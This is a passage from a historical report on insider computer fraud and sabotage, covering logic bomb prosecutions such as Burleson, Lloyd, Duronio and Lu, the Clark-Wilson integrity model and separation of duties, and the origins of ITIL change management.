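Defenders of the rule can reply that program fraud is rare in the records because it is hard to detect, and some evidence supports them. Bennett might have continued for much longer if the computer had not broken down, and the data processing manager's fraud lasted six and a half years. GAO noted that computers leave fewer written records than clerks do. Watts said that detection was mostly accidental and that nobody really knew how much computer crime there was.

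The published estimates don't help much. GAO said in its 1978 summary that 85% of computer crimes go unreported. Taber found no evidence for a similar estimate, that victims reported only a fifth of the crimes they detected, and noted that federal regulations required banks to report them. In any case, a bank can detect a fraud without reporting it, and AICPA's anonymous questionnaire gave banks a safe way to disclose such frauds. Some evidently still didn't, because the task force knew of significant cases that nobody had submitted.

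No survey can include frauds that the victims never noticed. But clerks' frauds also often went unnoticed until a tip, a customer's complaint or a substitute who took over the desk for a day exposed them. In AICPA's figures, 12 of the 19 bank frauds by supervisors and managers lasted more than a year, while none of the 12 by computer staff did. Those figures can't be taken too literally, since the fraud by the programmer who mailed false statements lasted 13 months and must have been counted under another heading.

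AICPA found three altered programs and 116 other frauds. For undetected cases to make altered programs as common as all the other frauds together, banks and insurers would have had to be about 39 times worse at finding altered programs than at finding other frauds. They may well have been somewhat worse, but 39 times seems unlikely. This is only a rough guide, because AICPA warned against drawing conclusions about frequency from its cases.

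Program fraud may have been rare because the rule worked. Many data centers had kept programmers away from the computer since the 1960s, and the programmers in the cases AICPA described in detail all had access that a strict data center would have refused them. Neither GAO nor AICPA compared companies that enforced the rule with companies that didn't, so their figures can't show how many frauds the rule prevented.

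The cases prove that a programmer who can change a live program can hide a theft from the reports his employer relies on, and can keep it hidden for years. But only a handful of examples have been proven, and the sums were mostly modest. If a bank in 1976 could have added only one new control against fraud, these records suggest that it should have had a second person check what the clerks entered.

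## Would the rule have stopped the known logic bombs?

The fraud surveys don't settle whether the separation rule prevents sabotage, because AICPA left sabotage out and GAO didn't count it separately. Saboteurs also behave differently from thieves. Bennett needed the bank's program to keep running without anyone noticing his change, but an employee who wants revenge may not mind if people notice the damage after he has left.

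A logic bomb suits that purpose. It is code that someone plants to do damage when a set date or condition arrives. Each time the code runs, it checks the condition, such as whether today is later than July 30, and does nothing until the condition is met. If the bomb is already in place when its author leaves, it can wipe out his former employer's files three weeks later, even if he lost his access on his last day. The separation rule could block him earlier, when he tries to put the code into production.

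### A programmer who was also the security officer

USPA paid about $2 million a month in commissions to about 450 agents, who drew up financial programs for clients. Donald Burleson was a senior programmer/analyst there. According to the Texas Court of Appeals in *Burleson v. State* (1991), he was also the technical security officer for the company's IBM System/38 computer and knew its operators' passwords.

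On Labor Day, September 2, 1985, when the office was closed, someone signed on at Burleson's terminal with both his security officer password and his personal one. By September 4 the system held two new programs. One deleted records from the commissions file, and the other copied programs, renamed the copies and moved them around the system.

USPA fired Burleson on September 19. At about 3 a.m. on September 21, someone turned on several terminals in the building, including the one in Burleson's old office. At 3:37 a.m. this person entered the instructions that started renamed copies of the deletion program. Burleson had handed in a set of keys, but the trial court heard that he had at least one more.

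That morning, staff checked a preliminary commissions report and found about 160,000 of the file's 400,000 records missing. USPA always ran this report two days before the final one, which issued the checks, so it learned of the damage before the checks were due. Two days later the whole computer shut down for four hours.

Duane Benson, the programmer who had written the commissions system, traced the deletions through printouts and the computer's history log. He testified that Burleson came to his house and admitted to the deletions and the shutdown. Burleson denied this and claimed to have been out of town on September 2 and 3. His evidence included a Texaco receipt dated September 3, 1985, on a form that Texaco did not use until October 1987. Burleson received seven years' probation and had to pay $11,800 in restitution.

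Only part of this was strictly a logic bomb. According to the court, somebody started the deletion by hand, although Texas Monthly describes a program meant to run once a month and destroy records. The shutdown fits the definition better, because Benson testified that Burleson had booby-trapped the computer in advance.

Burleson was both a programmer and a security officer at USPA. A strict separation rule would have barred him as a programmer from putting his deletion program on the live system, but as a security officer he could presumably have given himself any permission the rule took away. USPA therefore needed to give the two jobs to different people.

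USPA may have found the rule difficult to apply. According to Texas Monthly, the company had three senior systems analysts, and only two of them had the skill to do the damage. Benson had designed, written and tested the commissions system himself, so the company evidently didn't separate those jobs for its honest programmers either. He also worked out what had happened, which he could do because he knew the live commissions file well. If USPA had barred all programmers from production, it would have had to make an exception for him that morning.

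### A developer's kill switch

Davis Lu's case is a simpler test of the rule because his only role was developer. He worked from November 2007 to October 2019 for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, which PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* identifies as Eaton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his access to them.

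Prosecutors described three kinds of harmful code. Some of Lu's code kept starting new threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending the old ones, until the server crashed or hung. Other code deleted his coworkers' profile files. The third kind was a logic bomb, a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled Lu's account in Active Directory, its directory of user accounts. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

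The crashes began by August 4, 2019, and the kill switch went off on September 9, affecting thousands of users around the world. The department's two press releases on Lu's sentence differ on what happened that day. According to one, Eaton placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. According to the other, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Eaton dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Leave fits better with a job that lasted until October. In either version, Eaton triggered the kill switch by following normal procedure for a departing employee.

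Lu was caught because he made little effort to hide where the code came from. Engineers investigating the crashes traced the code to a computer running under his user ID and a server that only he could access, according to a court filing cited by PC Gamer. The kill switch was on the same server. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while his lawyers argued they were less than $5,000, ZME Science reported.

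The August crashes hit production servers, according to the indictment as summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. Lu's code may have reached them because he could install programs there, which the separation rule forbids. Or his own server may have had permission to act on them, in which case guarding the program library would have made no difference and Eaton would have had to cut the connection. Closing both routes would probably have stopped him from crashing the servers alone.

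Lu could still have hidden the kill switch inside an ordinary change and let the release operator install it. Testing would probably not have exposed it, because his account was enabled while he worked at Eaton and the program would have behaved normally unless a tester happened to disable that account.

Someone would have had to read Lu's code to find the logic bomb, but a quick reading should have been enough. No business program needs to check whether one developer still has a login, and Lu had named another of his programs "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". A more careful saboteur would have picked a less revealing name and a trigger that looked like ordinary business logic, such as the expiry of a software license.

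### Two administrators

A systems administrator keeps an organization's servers running. He installs software, manages user accounts and makes backups, and he can't do this work without access to production.

Timothy Lloyd worked for 11 years at Omega Engineering, a maker of heat-sensitive probes and measuring devices, and built the computer network at its New Jersey plant, according to Computerworld. The U.S. Department of Justice (1998) called him a network programmer, but after his trial it said he had been the company's file system administrator until Omega demoted him in August 1995. His access matters more than his title, because six months after the demotion he still had full control of the company's file server.

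He used that access to test a time bomb, a logic bomb triggered by a date. His time records showed him staying late on February 21, April 21 and May 30, 1996. The test worked, he restored the deleted data, and nobody at Omega noticed.

Omega fired him on July 10. Prosecutors said the bomb deleted the plant's manufacturing programs on July 30. Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000) reports that the first worker to log on the next morning set it off. Both accounts could be right if the bomb became active on July 30 and then ran when someone logged on.

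Lloyd had also made sure the company couldn't recover. Shortly before the attack, he moved the manufacturing programs from individual workstations to the central server, so a single deletion could destroy all of them. According to trial testimony, he had taken the backup tapes home and erased them by reformatting them. Prosecutors put Omega's losses at more than $10 million. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* adds $2 million for rewriting the programs and says the attack eventually led to 80 layoffs.

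Secret Service agents found a hard drive containing the bomb's code in Lloyd's garage. His lawyer argued that the deletion might have been a computer failure and that other employees could easily have done it, according to CIOL's *Computer programmer sentenced in NJ sabotage case*. A jury convicted him in May 2000. The trial judge then ordered a new trial because a juror had heard in the media about off-site computer sabotage, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2001), which restored the conviction after the government appealed. Lloyd's sentence was 41 months in prison and more than $2 million in restitution.

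Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber. His logic bomb took down up to 2,000 servers, according to InformationWeek's *Ex-UBS Systems Admin Sentenced to 97 Months in Jail*. He was angry that his 2002 bonus was $32,500 instead of the $50,000 he had expected, according to trial testimony summarized by the U.S. Department of Justice. He had complained repeatedly about his pay before he quit that February, PLANSPONSOR reported in *"Logic Bomb" Scheme Fizzles on Ex-UBS Worker* (2006).

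Duronio also hoped to profit from the damage. He spent $23,000 on put options, which pay off if a stock falls, but the company's stock stayed stable and he lost all the money. Such options expire, so he presumably knew roughly when the bomb would go off. A jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud. He was sentenced to eight years and one month in prison and had to pay $3.1 million in restitution, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Former Sys Admin Gets 8 Years for Computer Sabotage* (2006).

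### Developers and administrators under the rule

| | Burleson | Lloyd | Duronio | Lu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and date of damage | USPA, September 1985 | Omega Engineering, July 1996 | UBS PaineWebber, 2002 | Eaton, August and September 2019 |
| Job | Senior programmer/analyst and security officer | Administrator, demoted in 1995 | Systems administrator | Software developer |
| Access | Security officer's and operators' passwords | Unrestricted use of the file server | Enough to reach up to 2,000 servers | A server that only he could enter |
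| Trigger | Instructions entered by hand two days after his dismissal | A date 20 days after his dismissal | Probably a date, after he had quit | Loss of his own account |
| Loss | About 160,000 records and a four-hour shutdown | Over $10 million | $3.1 million, going by the restitution | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to prosecutors |
| Sentence | Seven years' probation | 41 months in prison | 97 months in prison | 48 months in prison |
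| Would the rule have blocked it? | Only if someone else had been security officer | No | No | Probably |

In principle, the rule covers Lloyd and Duronio too, since each put his own destructive code into production. But companies enforce the rule by denying production access to the people who write programs, and they can't deny it to the administrators who run the servers. An administrator also doesn't need much programming skill to do damage, because code that deletes a company's files can be far shorter than code that calculates its payroll.

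The rule may even add to an administrator's power. When a company takes production access away from its programmers, only the administrators and their managers can still see what is happening on the live servers. If Omega had barred every programmer from its file server in 1995, Lloyd would have had even less reason to worry that a colleague would find his bomb.

Developers are therefore the group the rule restrains, as long as they don't also hold a job that lets them bypass it. Burleson had such a job. Lu apparently didn't, but his employer had still left him a way into production.

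### What would restrain an administrator?

Three of these men prepared their attacks while they were still employed, although companies usually think about access only when somebody leaves. The activity on Burleson's terminal began 17 days before USPA fired him, Lloyd's first test came more than four months before his dismissal, and Lu's code was crashing servers five weeks before Eaton disabled his account. Lloyd, Duronio and Lu also had grievances that their employers knew about or could have guessed, because the employers had demoted Lloyd, disappointed Duronio over pay and cut back Lu's work.

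Omega took away Lloyd's position in August 1995 but left him the access that went with it. If he no longer needed unrestricted use of the file server, removing it that month would have prevented him from running the tests in 1996. A company should therefore review an administrator's access when his job changes as well as when he leaves.

When someone does leave, even a short delay in revoking their access can matter. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed, a contractor at Toyota, lost his job on the evening of August 23, 2012. A few hours later an attack disabled several of Toyota's servers, and investigators traced it to his Toyota laptop and user account, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (2015). The attack wasn't a logic bomb, and disabling his account before telling him he had lost his job would probably have prevented it.

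Disabling one account may not be enough. Burleson knew the operators' passwords and apparently had a spare key, so USPA would have had to change every password he knew and perhaps the locks. In Lu's case, disabling the account set off the kill switch, which is a reason to check what depends on an account before disabling it.

Backups limit the damage from an attack, but only if the administrator can't destroy them. In older data centers, a separate librarian kept the tapes away from the operators. Lloyd was in effect both operator and librarian. If someone else at Omega had kept a recent copy of the manufacturing programs, the company might have lost a few days of production instead of $10 million.

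The company also has to keep older copies. USPA had saved the commissions file on September 19, two days before the deletion, but hadn't preserved that copy. The court didn't fault USPA for this because nobody had a reason to keep the copy at the time. Logic bombs can sit in a system for months, so a recent backup of the programs may contain the bomb. Staff who restore it without checking it could cause the same damage again.

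Someone other than the administrator should also review scheduled jobs, the programs that a computer starts at set times or after set events. The reviewer lists every job, finds out who asked for it and what it does, and investigates any that nobody can explain. This resembles the daily count of programs that IBM recommended in 1976. At USPA, such a count would probably have revealed the new programs over the Labor Day weekend, more than two weeks before anyone used them.

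A list of names, like IBM's counts, won't reveal a bomb hidden inside a legitimate job. To find it, the reviewer needs to compare the job's code with an approved copy that the administrator couldn't have altered.

Logs mainly help after an attack. USPA's history log helped convict Burleson, even though he had been the security officer, and Lu's user ID identified him. A log might also have exposed Lloyd's tests, if somebody had asked why a demoted employee was deleting and restoring files late in the evening. GAO's advice that administrators shouldn't review their own logs applies here, because at a small plant the administrator may be the only person who reads them.

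If Omega had wanted to dismiss Lloyd safely, it could have done roughly this:

1. Before telling him, have another person copy the manufacturing programs and check that the copy works on a separate machine.
2. List the jobs and programs that run under his account or that he installed recently, and have someone who understands them read the unfamiliar ones.
3. Disable his account and change all the shared passwords he knows while a manager is giving him the news.
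4. Collect his keys, laptop and any tapes he has at home.
5. Keep the old backups for several months, in case the search missed something.

The second step is the difficult one. Lloyd had built the network, and probably few others at the plant understood it as well. Omega might have had to hire an outsider to search the server, who could easily have missed a few lines among the legitimate programs. The separate copy in step one is more dependable because it works even if nobody finds the bomb.

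All of this costs money, and a skilled administrator can still get around some of it. Dual authorization would come closer to doing for administrators what the separation rule does for developers. A company could require it for only the most destructive actions, such as erasing backups or installing a program on every server at once, because requiring it for everything would mean employing two administrators to do the work of one.

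### How common is sabotage by insiders?

We can't answer that question from these prosecutions, because a case reaches court only if the company notices the damage, suspects a person rather than a fault, reports him and gives prosecutors enough evidence. Sabotage is easier to notice than fraud because a factory stops working when it loses its programs, but sabotage can look like an accident. Burleson's defense suggested that the deletion was accidental, and Lloyd's lawyer suggested a computer failure. Some other company has probably believed a false explanation of this kind.

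Lloyd's tests also show that a planted logic bomb may never become a known case. If he had changed his mind in June 1996, Omega would never have known that he had planted one on its server.

The convictions people remember also tend to be for expensive attacks. The head of the Secret Service's Philadelphia office described Lloyd's attack as among the most costly computer sabotage cases in the country, so its $10 million cost is a poor guide to the cost of a typical case.

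Even a complete list of convictions wouldn't show whether administrators are more dangerous than developers. Two of the four men in the table were administrators, and more are easy to find. Jonathan Wolberg, a former systems administrator, received 33 months for sabotaging his old employer's server (U.S. Department of Justice, *Arizona Systems Administrator Sentenced For Sabotaging Ex-Employer’s Cloud-Computing Server*, 2014). Steven Kim, a former database administrator at GEXA Energy, received 12 months for hacking into its network (U.S. Department of Justice, *Houston Computer Administrator Sentenced to 12 Months in Prison*).

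As with the bank frauds, nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many people do each job. Suppose a group of companies employs 9,000 developers and 1,000 administrators, and courts convict three of each over ten years. The numbers of convictions are equal, but the rate among administrators is nine times as high.

The same caution applies to warning signs. Suppose those companies disappoint 2,000 of their 10,000 technical staff in a year with a small bonus, a demotion or a reorganization, and two of the 2,000 plant logic bombs. Both saboteurs had a grievance, but so did 1,998 people who did nothing. A manager who treated all 2,000 as suspects would be wrong about 99.9% of them, and would probably give some of them a new grievance.

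As with fraud, the cases also leave out anyone the rule stopped. The prosecutions do show that one person with enough access can destroy a company's programs and its backups together. Companies can guard against that without knowing how often it happens, much as they insure against fire without expecting one.

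## How did Clark and Wilson turn the rule into a formal model?

For about twenty years the separation rule was mostly a custom that auditors looked for. In 1987 David Clark, an MIT researcher, and David Wilson, director of information security services at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, tried to state it precisely enough for a computer to check. Their paper was called *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint it in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the objections of 38 specialists who met to discuss it in October 1987.

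### Why secrecy rules don't protect a ledger

The leading standard for secure computers at the time was the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983, which aimed to keep classified information from people without clearance. In its stricter grades, every file has a security level. A program that has read a secret file may write only to files at least as secret. This stops an authorized user, or a program acting for that user without their knowledge, from copying the secret into an unclassified file.

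Clark and Wilson argued that a business usually worries more about someone changing its records than about someone reading them. The Orange Book's levels don't help much with this concern, which they called integrity, because a bookkeeper who is allowed to write to the ledger can write anything there, including a payment to a supplier who doesn't exist. Clark and Wilson also noted that RACF, ACF2 and a similar product had earned only C ratings under the Orange Book, although companies thought they worked rather well.

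Bookkeepers protected the integrity of their records long before computers. They wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries. Under double-entry bookkeeping, each payment changed two accounts by matching amounts. Clark and Wilson called this kind of change a well-formed transaction, one that lets users alter records only in set ways that keep them consistent.

Consistent books can still be false, since a bookkeeper can record a payment for goods that never arrived and the accounts will balance. A computer can't check whether the goods arrived, so Clark and Wilson relied on segregation of duties to keep the records consistent with what actually happened.

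### The nine rules in a payables system

The model has four parts:

- A constrained data item is data whose integrity the system protects, such as the ledger.
- An unconstrained data item is data the system does not yet trust, such as the figures a clerk types from a paper invoice.
- A transformation procedure is a program certified to change protected data. No other program may change it.
- An integrity verification procedure checks that the protected data is valid, much as an accountant balances the books.

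Take a small company that pays its suppliers by computer. Its protected data consists of a ledger, a log, and files of orders, deliveries and invoices. The system holds this list of who may do what:

| User | Procedure | Protected data |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, the buyer | Place order | Orders |
| Omar, the storekeeper | Record delivery | Orders, deliveries |
| Lena, the invoice clerk | Record invoice | Orders, invoices |
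| Carl, the cashier | Pay invoice | Orders, deliveries, invoices, ledger |

Each row is an access triple of user, procedure and data. (Every procedure also adds to the log, which is not shown in the table.) Ruth orders 100 boxes at $8 each. Omar counts the boxes and records them, Lena enters the supplier's invoice for $800, and Carl runs Pay invoice. If the order, delivery and invoice match, the procedure reduces both the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by $800.

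Suppose Ruth invents a supplier. She can place an order and mail in a false invoice, which Lena will enter in good faith. But no boxes arrive, so Omar records nothing and Pay invoice does not issue a payment. To get the money, Ruth would have to recruit Omar. If she held all four triples, she could pay her invented supplier alone, and only a count of the storeroom would show that the boxes were missing.

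Each entry in the list has to name the user, the program and the data together. Suppose the company opens a southern branch with its own ledger and its own cashier, Nina, who also uses Pay invoice. If the system recorded only that Carl may run Pay invoice and that Pay invoice may change both ledgers, Carl could pay bills from Nina's ledger. A triple that names Carl, Pay invoice and the northern ledger prevents this.

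Clark and Wilson wrote nine rules. People have to certify that a system meets the C rules, while the computer enforces the E rules.

| Rule | What it requires | In the payables system |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly establish that all protected data is valid when they run. | A monthly check confirms that the ledger balances and every payment has an order, a delivery and an invoice. |
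| C2 | A transformation procedure must take valid data to a valid result. A security officer lists the data for which each procedure is certified. | Pay invoice changes cash and debt by the same amount. |
| C3 | The list of triples must separate duties adequately. | Nobody can both record deliveries and pay for them. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. | The log shows who paid which invoice, when and how much. |
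| C5 | A procedure that takes untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input is. | Record invoice rejects a negative price. |
| E1 | Only a procedure certified for an item of protected data may change it. | Nobody can open the ledger in a text editor. |
| E2 | The system must keep the list of triples and refuse any action that is not on it. | Lena cannot run Pay invoice. |
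| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a procedure. | Carl enters a password. |
| E4 | Only someone with authority to certify a procedure or data item may change the lists for it, and that person may not run what he can certify. | Whoever certifies Pay invoice cannot pay invoices. |

### How rule E4 produces the separation rule

Suppose the company's programmer writes a procedure called Refund, which sends money to any account he types in. For him to use it on the live ledger, E1 requires Refund to be on the list of procedures certified for the ledger, and E2 requires a triple that joins his name to Refund and the ledger.

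If he has no authority to certify Refund, E4 forbids him to add either entry. If he has that authority, he can put Refund on the list, but E4 forbids him to run it. Either way, he needs somebody else. As Clark and Wilson wrote after the workshop, "it takes two people to bring a TP [transformation procedure] into execution."

E2 makes the system obey the list of triples but doesn't restrict who writes the list, so a list that lets the certifier of Refund run Refund would satisfy E2. E4 is therefore not just a particular case of E2, although the workshop's auditing group wanted to delete it for that reason.

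### Where the model and the separation rule differ

The separation rule keeps programmers from promoting their own programs to production, while E4 stops the person who certifies a program from running it. Clark and Wilson's prose goes slightly further than E4 by barring anyone who can "create or certify" a transaction from executing it on production data, but it still doesn't stop a programmer from certifying his own work.

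This matters because a dishonest programmer can let others run his code. If the Minneapolis bank had let Milo Bennett certify his patch to the overdraft report, and he had never run the report himself, he would have complied with E4. Clark and Wilson would presumably have objected that nobody should certify such a program under C2, but that helps only if someone other than Bennett does the certifying.

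The model is also stricter than the separation rule in one respect. In the payroll correction at the start of this report, the payroll manager who approved the new version would break E4 if she also ran the weekly payroll, even though the programmer still could not promote his own code.

E4 does little about careless mistakes. Carl is a second person, but he runs Pay invoice without reading its code, so he won't notice that it rounds incorrectly. The model depends on certification to find such errors.

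Two of the workshop's groups suggested a way to bring promotion into the model. The group on granularity concluded that transformation procedures are themselves protected data. The auditing group proposed treating a new program as untrusted input, which would become a production program only through a trusted promotion procedure. In the payables company, this would add a triple joining the release operator, a procedure called Promote program, and the program library. The certifiers could then use C3 to keep the programmer from holding that triple, which is the usual separation rule.

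The workshop's group on identity verification noticed that staff often update software from outside the running system, where its controls don't apply, so an update depends more on human care than a payment does.

### What certification has to establish

The argument for the model is by induction. A verification procedure establishes that the data is valid at the start. If every transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data, the data is still valid after any number of transactions.

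To certify Pay invoice, someone therefore has to show that it pays the right supplier the right amount, does so only when the records agree, and does nothing else. Someone must also show that it logs enough information and can handle any input. Finally, someone must review all the triples together to decide whether they separate duties sufficiently.

The computer can check that Carl is on the list, but it can't decide any of these questions alone. What counts as a valid payment depends on the company's business. It also can't deduce that two employees are married, or that they have conflicting motives and so are unlikely to steal together.

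The workshop's assurance group, which studied how far anyone could trust such a system, had its deepest doubts about the induction. In its report, which Katzke and Ruthberg printed, the group complained that Clark and Wilson used "valid" loosely. If valid means only that the books balance, a version of Pay invoice that sends the $800 to the programmer's own account is valid too. A stronger definition would catch this, but it would then be hard to show that all the data stays valid when each procedure keeps its own part valid. The group asked for a rigorous proof, even if only for a trivial system.

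It also doubted that verification procedures add much protection. A programmer would probably write the check from the same specification as the procedure it checks. If the specification omits refunds, the check will omit them too.

Clark and Wilson replied that they had wanted verification mainly as a practical safeguard, because nobody should fully trust the rest of the method. Accountants balance the books every year even when controls have worked well all year. Clark and Wilson agreed that the check must include something outside the computer, such as a stock count, and described it as one more separation of duties, because a thief would have to defeat two different procedures. That seems right for the payables company, where the internal check would miss a payment to the programmer's account but the supplier would notice that it hadn't been paid.

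### An IBM system that already worked this way

William Murray, who worked with Wilson at Ernst & Whinney, answered the charge that the model was only theory by describing IBM's Advanced Administrative System in a paper in the same proceedings. The system, begun in 1966, served tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of business transactions a day by the late 1980s.

The system ran only production work. Programmers wrote and tested programs on separate computers, and no function inside the production system could alter a program. When a manager enrolled a new user, the system looked up that person's job in the payroll file and blocked the enrollment if the person was a programmer. Only a central administrator could enroll a programmer, with written authorization from the director of information systems. Even then, the programmer could never run a program he had been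 responsible for.

When a program was promoted, the developer, the owner and the maintainer together certified that it met its specification, so the developer couldn't certify his own program alone.

Murray disagreed with Clark and Wilson on one point, their decision to leave the separation of duties, C3, to human judgment. IBM had tried that, and an early audit found many users with combinations of powers they shouldn't have had. Their managers couldn't keep track of all the conflicts, so IBM built a table that listed, for each type of transaction, the other types that the same person should not perform. At first IBM used the table only to warn managers. When later audits still found too many exceptions, IBM made the system refuse the conflicting combinations, and only security administrators could override a refusal.

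Four procedures make six pairs to check for conflicts and 300 make 44,850, which supports his argument. People still have to decide which pairs conflict, but a computer is much better at applying those decisions to every user.

Murray claimed that the system followed all nine rules and so tended to validate the model. The system does show that a large company could work this way for two decades, but Murray gave no figures for fraud or error, and he was a colleague of one of the model's inventors.

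### Collusion and the cost of certification

Clark and Wilson conceded that segregation of duties fails if employees collude, but said it had worked very well in practice. They suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that Ruth couldn't know in advance whether Omar or another storekeeper would receive her boxes. The workshop's group on correspondence with reality wanted to give tasks to people with different motives. It considered having two people type the same figures a weak form of separation, because both do the same job in the same way.

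One person can also pretend to be two. If Ruth had two user names, she could order boxes under one and record their arrival under the other, and the computer couldn't tell that both were hers. Clark and Wilson therefore required two people to register each user. The safeguard still depends on the people who do the registering, but one dishonest person among them can't create a false user alone.

The amount of work involved is harder to estimate. Honeywell was building a secure computer called LOCK on similar principles, and its designers found that even very simple applications needed large numbers of procedures and data items, all of which someone would have to certify. The granularity group recommended giving each procedure a single purpose and keeping it small enough that a manager can tell what it does. This makes each certification easier but increases the number of certifications, and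 nobody at the workshop estimated the total work. The assurance group raised the question of what the effort was worth by asking how an insurer would set the premium for a system that followed the rules.

### Fixed roles in a changing office

The payables list gives each person one fixed job, which is called static separation of duty. Michael Nash and Keith Poland, two British security consultants, thought real offices seldom work like that. Their 1990 paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. When invoices pile up, an idle officer helps to enter them, but no officer may verify an invoice he entered.

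They proposed a rule that applies to each invoice separately. A user may perform a step on an invoice if his job allows that kind of step and he has performed no other step on that invoice. This is a form of dynamic separation of duty, because what someone may do now depends on what he has already done. If Mary, a purchasing officer, enters invoice 1041 and a clerk enters 1042, Mary can verify 1042 but not 1041.

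The computer can enforce this cheaply. Each invoice carries a label with a space for every kind of step, and the system writes the user's name in the space when he completes the step. Before Mary verifies an invoice, the system checks three things:

1. Mary's job allows her to verify invoices.
2. This invoice is ready for verification.
3. Mary's name isn't already in another space on the label.

In 1988, Ravi Sandhu published a notation for specifying which roles may carry out each step of a transaction. Nash and Poland used it to write their rule in three lines, but said that Sandhu did not seem to have considered roles that overlap like this.

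Clark and Wilson had come to agree that static separation was too rigid, and they themselves distinguished it from dynamic separation in a 1988 draft. Their original E2 can accommodate both kinds because it names individual users and particular data. Some workshop participants had wanted to replace the users in E2 with job functions. That would have been simpler, but a system that records only that "a purchasing officer" entered invoice 1041 can't stop the same officer from verifying it.

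For the same reason, Nash and Poland rejected a claim by Theodore Lee, another participant, that slightly extended Orange Book controls could enforce the whole model. Lee's labels recorded roles, so they could keep clerks from authorizing payments. But if officers were allowed to enter invoices, nothing would prevent an officer from verifying an invoice he had entered himself.

Rigid rules can weaken control. Murray reported that when IBM's applications had fixed restrictions, managers soon met employees whose jobs needed a forbidden combination, and innocently gave them a second user name. Nash and Poland expected people to borrow passwords if only one authorized person was in the office at lunchtime and the system refused to let him continue. Their solution was to let a colleague repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like someone crossing out a signature and signing instead.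 If a clerk re-enters Mary's invoice, Mary can verify it. This works only if the clerk really checks the invoice.

Their other example was the RGL250, a hand-held device that financial institutions used to protect payment instructions. A clerk typed in an instruction, and two officers from different teams approved it before the device produced a code that the recipient could check. The clerk never identified himself, which breaks E3. Auditors still accepted the device because the officers answered for the clerk's accuracy, and several thousand were in use. E3 seems stricter than some businesses need, provided that the people who approve the work identify themselves.

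### Trust beneath the model

The rules protect the ledger only if nobody can bypass them. Participants at the 1987 workshop worried about "superzapping", in which someone uses a powerful utility program to change stored data directly. An administrator with as much access as Timothy Lloyd had at Omega could erase the ledger without running any certified procedure.

The usual reply was that the model needs a trusted computing base, meaning hardware and system software that enforce the rules and that users can't tamper with. The assurance group examined several existing and planned systems and concluded that enforcing the E rules was a solved problem. A trusted computing base deals with Carl and Ruth better than with the people who install and maintain it.

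Compilers raise a similar difficulty. A certifier who reads the source code of Pay invoice also has to trust the compiler. The company could certify the compiler as another procedure, but it would then have to trust whatever built the compiler. The assurance group found a similar loop in the list of users and passwords. This list is protected data, so a certified procedure must maintain it, but the system needs the list to decide who may run that procedure.

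Clark and Wilson admitted that their model relied on people with special privileges more than the military model did, since somebody has to register users, certify procedures and set up the separation of duties. They thought the most important next step was probably to automate this work. IBM had instead divided it among several managers, so that no single security officer controlled every list. Donald Burleson's case shows why dividing the work is sensible, since he was in charge of the permissions that E4 depends on.

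### What the two workshops concluded

Participants in the 1987 workshop considered the model a useful first approximation that was neither complete nor fully consistent. The closing session allowed only negative comments, which may have made the verdict harsher. Clark and Wilson accepted a suggestion to call their work a framework instead of a model, because so much of it depended on the particular application.

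NIST held a second workshop in January 1989, with 66 participants. According to *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989), the participants agreed on the need for practical ways to implement the access triples and for more research on separation of duties. They couldn't agree on a definition of integrity, and the group that studied models found none completely satisfactory. There was also firm opposition to writing an Orange Book for integrity, which participants considered premature.

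## Where did change advisory boards come from, and do they prevent errors?

Change advisory boards became common in offices through the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a series published by the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency (CCTA), which advised British government departments on computing. One booklet in the series, *Change Management* (1989), addressed the problem of computer services breaking when people changed them.

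CCTA began looking into good computing practice in the mid-1980s, according to the University of Utah's *History of ITIL*. It thought the government ran and supported its computer services very badly. Freshworks' *ITIL Through the Times* adds that nearly everyone else did too, so private companies soon bought the books. The first guidelines, in 1988, were called GITMM, in which G stood for "government" and the last M for "method". CCTA dropped the name a year later because the guidelines weren't a method and the G would put off buyers outside government, according to *Brief History of ITIL* (2007).

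IBM had been working on the same problem for longer. The Knowledge Academy's *History of ITIL* dates IBM's research on managing computer services to 1972 and its first published volume to 1980. IBM later claimed that its four "yellow books" on the subject, mostly by Edward Van Schaik, were key inputs to ITIL. *ITIL History* (2008) quotes the claim and ITWeb Brainstorm's *Identity management timeline* (2007) repeats it almost word for word, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. ManageEngine's *ITIL evolution* adds that IBM donated internal documents on configuration and change. IBM appears to have influenced ITIL, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

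The first booklets covered service levels, help desks, contingency planning and change. A book on security joined the series only after the second edition of 2000. This suggests that CCTA worried mainly about honest mistakes, such as somebody installing the wrong file and leaving pensioners unpaid, whereas auditors who asked for a separation rule were partly worried about theft. IBM had already held in 1976 that honest mistakes caused the most damage overall.

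### One change, from request to review

Suppose a government pensions office has to send its payments to the banks in a new file format. Under ITIL, the change goes roughly like this:

1. The payments manager fills in a request for change, which describes the new format, the reason for it and the banks' deadline.
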